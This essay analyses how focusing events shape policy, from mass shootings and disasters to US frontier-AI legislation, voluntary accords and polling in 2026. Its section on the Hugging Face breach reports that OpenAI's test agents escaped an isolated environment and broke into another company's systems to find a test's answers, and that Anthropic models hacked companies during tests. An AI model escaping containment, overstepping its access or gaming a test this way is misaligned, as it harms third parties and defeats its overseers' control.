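*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) examines how American state legislatures respond to mass shootings. States suit this kind of study because each writes many of its own gun laws and a shooting happens in one state at a time. Using data from 1989 to 2014, the study compares firearm bills and laws in a state after a mass shooting with those in other years and other states.

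A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 per cent over the following year. The number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, but there was no significant change in the laws enacted where Democrats were in control.

So a shooting reliably gets legislators to write bills, but it does not reliably produce the tighter laws people usually mean when they say an event "forced" a government to act. The shooting opens a policy window in Kingdon's sense, and the party in power decides which proposals pass. Suppose a state normally sees 40 firearm bills a year and passes one law that loosens restrictions. On these estimates, a shooting would lead to six more bills under either party, and one more law loosening restrictions if Republicans were in charge.

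Some of the gap between bills and laws may come from how the effects are measured. States pass few gun laws in any year, so a finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a modest effect. A one-year period also misses slower reforms, such as the building law that California passed three years after the Coalinga earthquake. A very large shooting probably prompts bills all over the country, which makes other states a poor comparison and the estimate for the state where it happened too low.

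Voters near a mass shooting seem to move against Republicans, the party that opposes gun control. In *Sticking to One's Guns*, Yousaf (2021) argues that the location of mass shootings is largely random once population is taken into account, and finds that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties that had one. Comparing successful mass shootings with failed ones gave a similar result, which makes it less likely that the affected counties were already turning away from Republicans.

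Two things could explain why Republicans lose votes in those counties while Republican legislatures loosen gun laws. One county is a small part of a state, so most legislators answer to voters somewhere else. A shooting also makes guns a more pressing issue for people who want to carry one. Neither study settles which explanation is right.

The politics may also change. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review, a business-school publication, that he expects better-organised gun-control supporters to arrive with specific policies each time the issue makes the news. Passing a law does not end the dispute, since more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had adopted resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun restrictions, according to the same article.

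### Why preparing for a disaster wins few votes

Officials who know about a slow problem may still have reasons to leave it alone. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They also estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage.

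A president with $10 million to spend could send it to a flooded county, where people know that they need help and can see who sent it. Spent on flood defences, the same money might prevent $150 million of damage, at the estimated $15 per dollar spent, but perhaps ten years later and under another president. The people whose houses stay dry may never learn that the defences saved them. A president who cares only about the next election will choose relief, even after reading every warning about floods.

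This explanation for neglect differs from Jones and Baumgartner's, in which attention is scarce and officials fail to act because they are watching something else. The president in the example is paying attention and has worked out that prevention is not worth it politically. Better indicators would help officials who have overlooked a problem, but would do very little to change this president's decision. Slow problems are especially likely to be neglected, because they can go on for decades without giving a politician an occasion to arrive with visible help.

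The spending was not assigned at random, and presidents might have sent relief to places where their party was already gaining, which would make relief look more popular than it is. The $15 estimate describes the value of preparedness in general, and further spending may achieve less once a government has built the most useful defences.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* explains why a government might underinvest in preparedness, but this does not imply that it will invest nothing. Governments do sometimes prepare, as California did for earthquakes.

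### Eighty-five countries and no sign of reform

The strongest evidence against the idea that disasters bring reform comes from Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They used records of 10,976 natural hazard events and policy data from 85 countries to examine whether countries with more frequent or more severe disasters later improved their policies for reducing disaster risk.

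The policy data come from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated plan that countries adopted in 2005 to reduce disaster losses. In four rounds between 2007 and 2015, governments rated their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 for a minor achievement to 5 for a comprehensive one. Nohrstedt and colleagues averaged each country's ratings for 2007–2011 and for 2011–2015 and treated the difference as policy change. They compared this change with deaths, people affected, economic losses and the number of events in 2007–2011, each relative to the country's long-term average.

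Most countries reported progress, with 63 improving, 6 staying the same and 17 declining (these counts total 86, although there were 85 countries). Countries with unusually bad disasters generally improved slightly less than the others, but the relationship was very weak and remained so when the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and types of hazard. Daniel Nohrstedt said in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that neither a country's level of development nor the type of disaster affected its tendency to change.

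How the researchers measured severity explains part of the conflict with the case histories. Australia recorded 21 deaths, almost three times its normal level, while Canada recorded 15, less than half its normal level. Both countries reported practically no change in policy. But 21 deaths from storms and floods over several years would not be a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The total also cannot include the Black Saturday bushfires, which killed 173 people in Victoria in February 2009 and led to a royal commission, so the comparison omits the most obvious Australian candidate for a focusing event in those years.

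The policy measure is also broad. Florida's revision of a building code after Hurricane Andrew would barely have changed a national score covering 22 activities, and the Oil Pollution Act would not have counted. Governments rated themselves, although Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the ratings of Chile and Swaziland, the two countries that reported the most change.

A more serious difficulty is timing. Suppose a disaster in 2008 led a country to raise its score from 2 in the first round to 4 in the second and later rounds. Its average would be 3 for 2007–2011 and 4 for 2011–2015, so the data would show an improvement of one point instead of two. If the country had reacted before its first report, the data would show no improvement. This design is therefore weakest at detecting a response within Birkland's two-year period. Adjusting for the starting score does not solve the problem, because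 that score may already reflect the reform.

A government that neglects building standards will tend to suffer more deaths and report less progress, so neglect could explain the slightly negative relationship even if disasters do not make policy worse. Comparing each country with its own past reduces this bias but does not remove it.

Even with these allowances, a sample of 85 countries would probably show some sign of it if disasters regularly led governments to protect people better, or if worse disasters regularly led to larger reforms. Such rough data could hide a modest effect, but a strong and general one is hard to believe. The case histories are a poor guide to what usually happens, though they are still credible accounts of what can happen when a bill is ready or specialists have organised.

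The pairs of countries that Nohrstedt and colleagues pick out for further study support the same conclusion. Chile and Japan are both rich and had disasters of similar severity relative to their own histories, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed. Something about the two countries other than the severity of their disasters must explain the difference.

Nohrstedt and colleagues found only a few significant differences between types of hazard, which bears on Birkland's contrast between American earthquake and hurricane policy. If earthquakes led to more reform simply because they strike without warning, they should do so in other countries too. The finding therefore makes it more likely that the American contrast is due to the country's earthquake specialists, though a global average is weak evidence about any one country.

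### Emails to state legislators about AI

Unlike these researchers, who had to study events as they happened, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff chose what to send legislators. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices to test whether stories attract policymakers' attention better than expert information does on a subject as technical as AI (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023).

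Each office received one of six versions of the email at random. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they presented AI as a matter of technological competition or of ethics. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, give two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. An office counted as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI for legislators.

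Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two were equally effective. They also found no difference between the economic and the ethical versions, whatever the legislator's party. Schiff's later study of Congress did find an advantage for the economic side, but it looked at the agenda of Congress, which is very different from replies to emails.

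The percentages are relative, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the plain email. If 10% did, expert information would raise the rate to 12.8% and stories would raise it to 13.4%. With about 2,400 offices in each group, that gap of 0.6 percentage points could easily be chance. On those assumptions, stories might be ahead by as much as 2.5 points, or expert information by as much as 1.3. The experiment is good evidence that both increase responses, but weaker evidence that they are equally effective.

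The experiment counts against the claim that only vivid events move legislators, because offices responded to a fact sheet about AI when no AI disaster was in the news. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, so the emails were not just reaching people who already worked on the subject. But all the emails went out in the same quiet period, so the experiment cannot show how much more attention the same fact sheet would have received in the week after a serious AI accident. That comparison is closer to what Birkland's theory is about.

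Many steps also separate clicking a link from passing a law. The person who clicked may have been an aide. Someone would then have to persuade the legislator, draft a bill, get it through committee and win a majority in each chamber. In the gun study, mass shootings led to more bills but no matching rise in tighter laws, even though writing a bill takes much more work than opening an email. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded to the emails much more often, which suggests that some offices ignored them for lack of time.

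Other experiments have come closer to real decisions. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He randomly chose which legislators received information about each bill, then checked whether legislators changed their positions. A similar experiment with AI bills would show far more about lawmaking than clicks do.

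The results may also be out of date. Schiff and Schiff sent their emails about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had a settled position on AI. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines how parties come to divide over a new issue. If AI became as partisan as guns, the same incident could push legislatures in opposite directions.

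Researchers are also testing whether people can be made to feel a slow problem before it produces an event. One experiment in *The As-If Machine* (2026) randomly divided 1,007 American adults into three groups. Participants in the "AIM" group spent about six minutes working with an AI system to write a personal account of waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants.

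AIM stands for As-If Machine, the writing tool. A second group read about a girl whose cancer a new immunotherapy had cured, and a third used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers then measured how close the problem felt to participants and what they thought about the policy.

The unrelated writing task is a useful control because it separates the effect of imagining the harm from the novelty of writing with an AI system. But the participants were members of the public, and the subject was science funding. To learn about AI policy, researchers could give some legislators an account of a real AI incident and others a chart of rising benchmark scores, then compare how many in each group sponsored a bill.

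## Government attention to AI, 2016 to December 2026

Federal agencies had been writing AI plans for about five years when Schiff and Schiff emailed state legislators in 2021. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 of these documents from 2016 to 2020, coding more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, indicators and events they mentioned.

The documents seldom mentioned harm. Almost 96 per cent of the events and 84 per cent of the indicators they cited concerned the economy, international rivalry, technical progress or expert opinion. Forty documents mentioned at least one event of this kind, and only ten mentioned a scandal, a disaster or a protest. The press had by then covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but the documents mentioned very few of these incidents.

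Officials discussed the ethics of AI in 57 documents, nearly as many as the 59 in which they discussed innovation, but mostly in general terms. Schiff suggests that concerns such as privacy did better because they seemed to have a technical fix, whereas nobody had a feasible and widely acceptable proposal for others, such as inequality. This is close to Kingdon's view of which proposals survive.

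Schiff did all the coding himself, and most of the documents came from the executive branch, which may be less inclined than Congress to dwell on scandals. He also used "focusing event" much more loosely than Birkland, counting technical advances, games and military developments, and most of his events would not meet Birkland's definition. His study shows that agencies justified their interest in AI by citing opportunity and rivalry, but not how they would have reacted to a serious accident.

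### Rising attention without a disaster

Congress paid much more attention to AI after 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

The jump in 2023 followed the spread of generative AI tools, which produce text and images on request. No disaster accompanied the jump. A popular product does not meet Birkland's criteria for a focusing event, but legislators could try the tools themselves, and Kingdon counted a policymaker's personal experience among the things that can push a subject onto the agenda.

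Lawmaking grew as well. American states passed fewer than ten AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, including 20 in California. Federal agencies issued one AI-related regulation in 2016 and 58 in 2025. Congress passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other national legislature in the G20, though none was a comprehensive AI law.

These counts give a narrow law the same weight as a sweeping one, and the state figures include only laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence". The number of witnesses depends on how many people each committee invites. Still, all the series rose steeply before any of the events of 2026.

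In the same data, industry supplied 13 per cent of the witnesses in the Congress of 2017–2018 and 37 per cent in the one that began in 2025, while the share from government fell from 35 to 10 per cent. Oil companies testified less often after the Exxon Valdez spill than before it, but AI companies were already the largest group of witnesses when they had their own accident.

### Washington in June 2026

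On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on national security and frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It set up a voluntary scheme for companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls at the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the month as "an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight".

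On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law takes the place of state law. The Illinois legislature had already passed its own bill on the safety of frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

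A good deal of government attention to AI therefore came before the events of July. On 14 July the administration also launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software weaknesses that AI models find, and three days later Bloomberg reported that it was considering an independent regulator to vet new models.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a platform where developers store and share AI models. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its computers, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had deliberately left some safeguards off. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

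The agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm.

The breach fits most of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event. It was sudden, it affected a definable community of developers, and Hugging Face's chief executive called it "possibly the first of its kind". It did little harm but suggested that greater harm was possible. It fits less well with the criterion that everyone should learn of the event at about the same time. OpenAI decided when to reveal its part and how to describe it, which gave it a head start in framing the event that oil companies did not have after the Exxon Valdez spill in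 Prince William Sound.

In a second disclosure, on 30 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. This second accident was what Kingdon calls an accompaniment to the first.

### Three bills in three days

Members of Congress introduced three bills on frontier AI between 21 and 23 July. The dates of the texts suggest that the breach did not prompt this legislation, although the introduction dates alone make it look like a response within two days.

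| Bill | Earliest public or dated text | Lead over OpenAI's disclosure | Introduced | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Draft of 4 June | 47 days | 23 July | Outside evaluation of the most powerful models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft of 13 July | 8 days | 23 July | Means to slow or shut down a model, with federal power to order it |
| Secure AI Development Act | Release of 21 July | Less than a day | 21 July | Access for government testers before a model's release |

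The FRONTIER Act's sponsors developed it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. On the day they introduced it, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described a bill from six House members that would require independent security audits. The number of sponsors, the date and the contents match those of the FRONTIER Act. Readers of that story would have had little reason to suspect that the bill's origins went back to early June.

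Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, came closest in time to OpenAI's disclosure. The news service MLex listed his package of AI proposals at 15:15 GMT on 21 July, in *US Senator Warner releases AI framework* (2026), and Henrys confirms in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Warner made his testing proposal before OpenAI spoke that day. Warner could have read Hugging Face's own announcement five days earlier, but he is unlikely to have put together a package covering data centres, jobs and national security in that time. After OpenAI's disclosure, he said the incident was "precisely why we need secure testing".

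Kingdon's model describes this quite well. The proposals already existed, and their sponsors attached them to a new problem as soon as one appeared. Warner's remark is almost a textbook case of coupling, since he presented a bill from that morning as the answer to news from later the same day.

His bill also shows that a proposal can be modest even when the headline about it is alarming. The law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that companies would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before releasing it. They would not need the agency's approval to release the model, and nobody could make them fix any problems the agency found.

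Companies, researchers and watchdog groups had remedies ready, as did the sponsors of bills. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched an alliance to promote open security tools. It cited Hugging Face, which had contained the breach with a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. More than 1,100 researchers and executives at AI companies petitioned the government to support tools for slowing down automated AI development. Watchdog groups wanted Congress to investigate OpenAI.

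Different groups used the same incident to argue for testing models, shutting them down, sharing them more freely and developing them more slowly. This looks like an example of what Birkland predicted in 2019, that the range of proposals would widen immediately after an event. However, nobody has counted the proposals before and after the breach, and several of these groups already wanted the same things in June.

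### A kill switch with an exception for tests

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order them to act, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

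The bill's text on the website of Lieu's office is stamped 13 July at 1:07 p.m., three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the breach, but many people took the bill for a response to it. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story that the office posted on its website, reports that the two men introduced the bill "in light of" OpenAI's admission.

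Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted the bill's early date, but its headline overstated how early it was. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill after the breach. They probably drafted it after the breach too, because the agents did their work over a single weekend, which was 11–12 July at the latest given that Hugging Face reported it by the following Thursday. The sponsors still wrote the bill before the breach became public, which is what matters for the theory.

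The bill's contents are further evidence. The Secretary can act only after a "covered incident", which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they escaped, so Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would apparently not trigger the new power.

The government's lawyers could answer that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company would surely argue that the phrase covered its evaluation. The Secretary could revise the definitions of covered companies and covered technology each year, but not the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to settle the question.

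The bill might not cover one of the two models, an unreleased prototype, even if the exception for tests did not apply. The bill applies to technology that a company offers to others and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, and the prototype has no customers or revenue.

If the breach had prompted the bill, the sponsors would probably have made sure that the bill covered it. The events of June are a more likely prompt. The sponsors' press release also mentioned Anthropic's models and said that the Commerce Department had used export law to shut them down. In June, an official who wanted to stop a dangerous model had only a trade rule to use, and a bill that creates a power for that purpose would fix this.

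Critics made the same mistake about timing as the bill's supporters. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". That charge is largely unfounded, given the date on the draft. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, made a better objection when he told the magazine that the government was very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough against an intrusion. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

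Birkland found a similar mismatch after Columbine, when Congress adopted the measures that were available to it. The Kill Switch Act differs from those measures in one respect, because it and the breach both broadly concern a model that its developer cannot control. The breach made that subject vivid but did not shape the Act's remedy.

### Calls to slow down and a voluntary accord

Attention rose again in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned early in the month and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. The warning spread widely online. His resignation resembles the expert concern that Schiff counted as an event, rather than an accident or a new measurement, though Schiff found that federal documents from 2016–2020 hardly mentioned such warnings. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace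 its development of frontier AI.

President Trump rejected the idea, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The heads of some of the regulated companies were asking for a slower pace and the president was refusing, a reversal of the usual pattern in which governments propose restraint and companies resist it.

On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord instead. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

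The signing came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, faster than most legislation passes. A president can announce an agreement without a committee hearing or a vote. Like the voluntary testing scheme of June, the accord let the administration show that it was dealing with the problem while leaving companies free to continue. People may then lose interest, as in Downs's account of public attention.

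It is hard to say what brought the accord about. By the end of September the administration had to consider the breach, Anthropic's disclosure, the resignation, the industry's appeals and an election five weeks away. But the White House had been negotiating voluntary standards with the companies since at least the start of July, when the election was approaching but none of the other events had happened. Those talks might well have led to some kind of accord even without those events.

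### The midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the election of 3 November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, dated 1 December, report a count of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, with three seats not included, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

The election makes it much harder to tell how the breach by an AI system affected government attention. Candidates had talked about AI throughout the campaign, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that Warner had made AI a defining issue of his re-election race in Virginia, where data centres and jobs were already contentious, so he had a reason to announce an AI package in July even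 without the breach.

Introducing a bill also takes a candidate very little effort. The House numbers its bills in order from the start of each two-year Congress, and the FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925, so members had introduced nearly ten thousand by the end of the summer. Three more on AI are evidence that their sponsors wanted to be seen acting on the subject, but little evidence of what the House was prepared to pass.

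The election led to a lame-duck session, in which the old Congress meets until the new one takes over in early January. Any bill it does not pass by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. The 1980 election set back the oil-spill bill in this way.

The change of majority has already altered the bargaining over the FRONTIER Act. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add rules on AI systems that help build their successors. The bill, which both parties supported in July, could therefore return in January as a stronger Democratic bill with fewer Republican votes.

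### What held the bills back

By 1 December, 133 days after OpenAI's disclosure, there was no sign that any of the three bills had become law. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September. The bill was still being revised in November. Outside groups were still asking for a federal power to halt dangerous models, a power the Kill Switch Act would have created.

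Part of the delay comes from rivalry over who should be in charge. The Kill Switch Act gives the main role to the Department of Homeland Security, the FRONTIER Act to the Commerce Department and Warner's bill to the National Security Agency. These agencies answer to different committees in Congress. Several groups of officials and legislators each wanted control of AI policy, so there was no policy monopoly for the breach to destroy, but rivalry among such groups can block a law as effectively as a monopoly can.

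The new majority has the same difficulty. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but he failed to replace Chuck Schumer as Democratic leader, and Schumer had not given his view on the idea.

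Federal preemption of state laws was a second obstacle. Thirty-six state attorneys general had opposed any broad federal ban on state AI laws, according to Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle*. President Trump had taken the other side, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Many Republicans and companies also want one national rule. A bill therefore loses some support whether it overrides state laws or leaves them in place.

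The oil-spill bill stalled over nearly the same preemption question until the Exxon Valdez wreck. The Hugging Face breach put far less pressure on the two sides to compromise. Nobody died, there was no visible destruction comparable to an oil-covered coastline, and members of Congress who held out over preemption in the autumn of 2026 did not have to justify their decision to people who had lost their livelihoods, as fishermen had after the spill.

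The third obstacle is President Trump, who remains in office after the election and can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The Democrats have 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. They would need four Republican votes even to end debate on an ordinary bill in the Senate.

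It is too early to conclude that the breach has failed as a focusing event. The same 133-day limit, applied to the Exxon Valdez spill, would have ended on 4 August 1989, about a year before the Oil Pollution Act. Birkland's usual two-year period for the breach runs until July 2028. But a bill can pass very quickly when nearly everyone agrees, as the first COVID-19 funding bill did when it became law two days after members introduced it.

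The breach may also have had a lasting institutional effect. In November a cross-party group of House members founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. They want it to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, find out why, and advise Congress on what to do. A caucus has no legal powers, but California's earthquake specialists began with less institutional support, and the caucus could keep a group of informed legislators together between incidents.

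AI measures could also pass as part of larger bills. The House version of the annual defence bill, which passed in July by 216 votes to 212, would set up a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents. The programme would cover only the military, and the Senate still had to agree to it.

### The Nvidia scandal

A second event in the autumn, concerning Nvidia's sales to China, had a faster effect, although no AI system had malfunctioned. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, but in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

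On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. It also reported that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed was a large customer of Nvidia and already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang acknowledged the relationship on 8 November and resigned four days later, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump lobbied its members.

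The government acted within weeks:

| Date | Action | Days after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Commerce Department issues an interim rule on Chinese firms renting restricted chips through data centres abroad | 18 |
| 19 November | House committee chair releases records of export licences | 21 |
| 23 November | Commerce Department puts Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist | 25 |

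Two of these steps changed the rules that companies must follow, and neither needed a vote. That probably explains most of the difference in speed between this case and the breach. The Commerce Department already had legal power over chip exports, whereas the July bills proposed a new power over AI models.

Members of both parties in Congress tried to add chip restrictions to the final defence bill, and both parties' House leaders supported the idea. Lau and colleagues name four bills that supplied the wording. At least three were older than the scandal, because the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875), the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) and the MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) all have lower numbers than the FRONTIER Act received in July. The fourth, the BLADE Act, has a higher Senate number than Warner's bill of 21 July, so it could have been introduced before or after the scandal.

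Once again, the proposals existed before the scandal. The scandal added a story about a famous businessman, a suspected spy and a president who intervened on the businessman's behalf. It did not show how much computing power China had gained. By May, according to licence records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had yet been shipped.

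Those records complicate this account because they are an indicator, and a rather alarming one for people who worry about China. They had existed since the spring, but the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them three weeks into the scandal, when many more people wanted to read them. The scandal may have given this indicator the push that Kingdon described.

Chip controls also had advantages that the July bills lacked. They fit the concern with geopolitical rivalry that had dominated the federal documents in Schiff's study. No state has its own export policy to defend, so preemption was not an issue. Sponsors could also attach their wording to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year.

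That last advantage also weakens the case that the scandal mattered. Supporters of chip controls would probably have tried to use the defence bill without it, and the election had just made Republican leaders more willing to settle matters before they lost the House. On 1 December legislators were still circulating revised versions of the chip provisions, and Huang was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

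## What opinion surveys show about attention to AI

Members of Congress up for reelection in November 2026 could find a poll to support almost any view of how much the public cared about AI. Most Americans agreed, when asked, that AI might endanger humanity, but hardly anyone named technology as the country's most important problem. Both can be true because polls measure several things.

Belief is whether people think a risk exists. Concern is how much the risk worries them once a pollster has brought it up. Salience is whether the subject comes to mind without a prompt or affects how people vote.

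The agenda depends most on salience, because voters' attention is scarce too. Suppose 62 per cent of voters believe AI is dangerous, but all of them vote based on prices. A legislator could ignore AI without losing a vote. But if just 5 per cent would switch parties over AI, a legislator in a close race would have to take a position. Governments can act without much public interest when specialists push for action, as California did on earthquakes, but public pressure helps a lot when a proposal has organised opponents.

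### Belief in the danger barely moved

In a six-day Ipsos poll of Americans for Reuters that ended on 5 October 2026, 62 per cent of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, which carries the Reuters story, describes this as roughly the same share of voters as in August 2025.

In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic had disclosed similar accidents, and one of its researchers had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. If such events change what people believe about AI, the share should have risen.

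The word "could" may partly explain the flat result. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 1% in 2025 and 50% a year later might have given the same answer both times. Opposite shifts may also have cancelled out, for example if Democrats became more worried and Republicans less so. The result therefore shows little net change in people's answers, but they may still have come to feel more strongly about the subject or to think about it more often.

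In the October poll, 57 per cent of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress.

Reuters and Ipsos have also asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who said so rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest figure so far, but if the August sample was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap.

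Even a clear rise would not show which event caused it, because between the two polls Americans heard about the resignation and Amodei's call to slow down, while candidates were campaigning on data centres. Researchers could learn more by comparing people who happened to be interviewed just before an event with those interviewed just after it.

News of the slowdown calls reached a large part of the public. In the September poll, 69 per cent said they had followed it, although people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news. Some 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

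### Few Americans name technology unprompted

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the country's most important problem. Its list of answers has no AI category, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology". These figures come from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* page and, for January and February, from its July results.

| Share naming each problem in 2026 (%) | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
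|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers/technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment/jobs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Environment | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of living | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Government/poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |

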